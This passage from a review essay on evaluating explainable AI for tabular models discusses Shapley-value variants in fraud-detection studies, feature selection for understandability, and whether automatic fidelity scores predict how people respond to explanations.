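The fraud trials didn't compute fidelity scores for the explanations, but a larger study, also from Feedzai and its academic partners, did (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*). It compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what replaces a removed feature. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on five tables, including German Credit, Adult, HELOC and a set of real card payments. Participants always saw the model's score, and usually also a chart of the four largest contributions.

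No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident than they were without an explanation, with odds ratios of up to 1.58 (1 means no effect). The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the zero baseline, the odds ratio was 1.04, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a person's accuracy from 75% to 82%, so the study could have missed a useful gain.

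The zero baseline had the best score on a deletion test, which removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but people were least likely to call it clear. They found the version that draws every removed feature independently the clearest, although it makes impossible combinations of values more likely. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared scores with responses case by case, no automatic measure was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

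This is the most direct evidence from tabular data that fidelity scores don't predict how people respond. But the researchers related the scores to clarity and confidence, not to whether people decided correctly, and a faithful explanation of a doubtful prediction arguably should lower confidence. They also report that more concentrated explanations went with lower confidence. Their sparsity measure falls as an explanation becomes more concentrated, so this interpretation is right only if they reversed the scale first.

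### Choosing features that people understand

A faithful explanation can still fail if the reader doesn't know what the features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried to fix this before training the model. They asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two tables, collecting about 30 ratings per feature. One table was for predicting which telephone customers might switch companies, and the other for predicting smoking from medical measurements. From the eight or nine most informative features in each table, a program kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, a second model used the five most informative features regardless of the ratings.

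On the medical table, the second model used a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, while the first used age and weight instead. The other three features were the same. Choosing understandable features cost almost nothing:

| Table | Five understandable features | Five most informative features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 75.3% | 75.4% | 73.3% |
| Smoking | 75.5% | 75.4% | 83.1% |

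The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The last column shows results from untuned models, averaged over 50 splits of the data, so the comparison with it is rough. Still, cutting the medical table from 24 features to five to keep the explanations short seems to have lowered both models' scores by about 7.6 points, which a hospital might not accept.

The researchers turned TreeSHAP values into sentences and recruited 126 people to judge them. Of these, 59 rated the explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher on the telephone table and 0.08 higher on the medical one, but neither difference was significant. Another 60 saw the two explanations of a case side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time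 on the telephone table (95% interval 55.3% to 72.8%) and 71.6% on the medical one (59.3% to 81.3%).

A side-by-side choice is more sensitive than a rating, so the two results are compatible. But both methods measure opinions, and Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the model's output better. Their understandability score also covers more than understanding, because three of its eight questions ask whether the feature is important, fair or appropriate to use. The same explainer produced the explanations for both models, so a fidelity benchmark would probably not have favored either set, even though readers preferred one.

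### Fidelity as a first filter

One view is that explainers should pass a fidelity test before anyone spends money on participants. Katakam warns that people who choose explainers by reputation may get plausible but inaccurate explanations, and then use them to contest decisions or check for bias. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of automatic measures, adds that judging explanations by how plausible they look can mislead, and that developers who evaluate their own systems tend to see what they expect. Fidelity scores cost little to compute and don't depend on anyone's impression. The heatmap experiment supports this view, since people given poor explanations did little better than guessing and often believed they understood.

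The opposing view is that fidelity scores mean little until someone tests the explanations on people. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys and finds that researchers rely heavily on automatic proxies, although tests with people reveal more about practical value. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* identified 128 papers with such tests, but 13 of them didn't report how many people took part. The second fraud trial is the best evidence for the opposing view. Replacing a real explanation with random features reduces fidelity about as much as possible, yet it made no measurable difference to the analysts' accuracy or to the revenue lost.

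The effect of fidelity can also depend on the model's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system but high-fidelity ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in a highly accurate system.

Supporters of the second view could also reject the heatmap experiment, because it measured forward simulation. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier work in which success at that task didn't predict better decisions. Baer and colleagues reply that predicting the model's output is a minimum requirement, and that an explanation that fails it is unlikely to help in practice. That seems right for someone who relies on the explanation, but the fraud analysts didn't have to rely on one, because they had the transaction data and years of experience.

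The two views conflict only when someone uses a fidelity score to choose the best explainer. Rejecting an explainer that does no better than random numbers is reasonable, but none of these experiments gives a reason to prefer one that scores a few hundredths higher than another. Whether an explanation is needed also depends on its purpose. The retailer can leave out explanations if they only slow fraud analysts down, but an applicant refused by the bank needs the true reason whether or not it improves anybody's decisions. If the bank blames her short time in her job when the real problem was her debt, she could stay in that job for years and be refused again.
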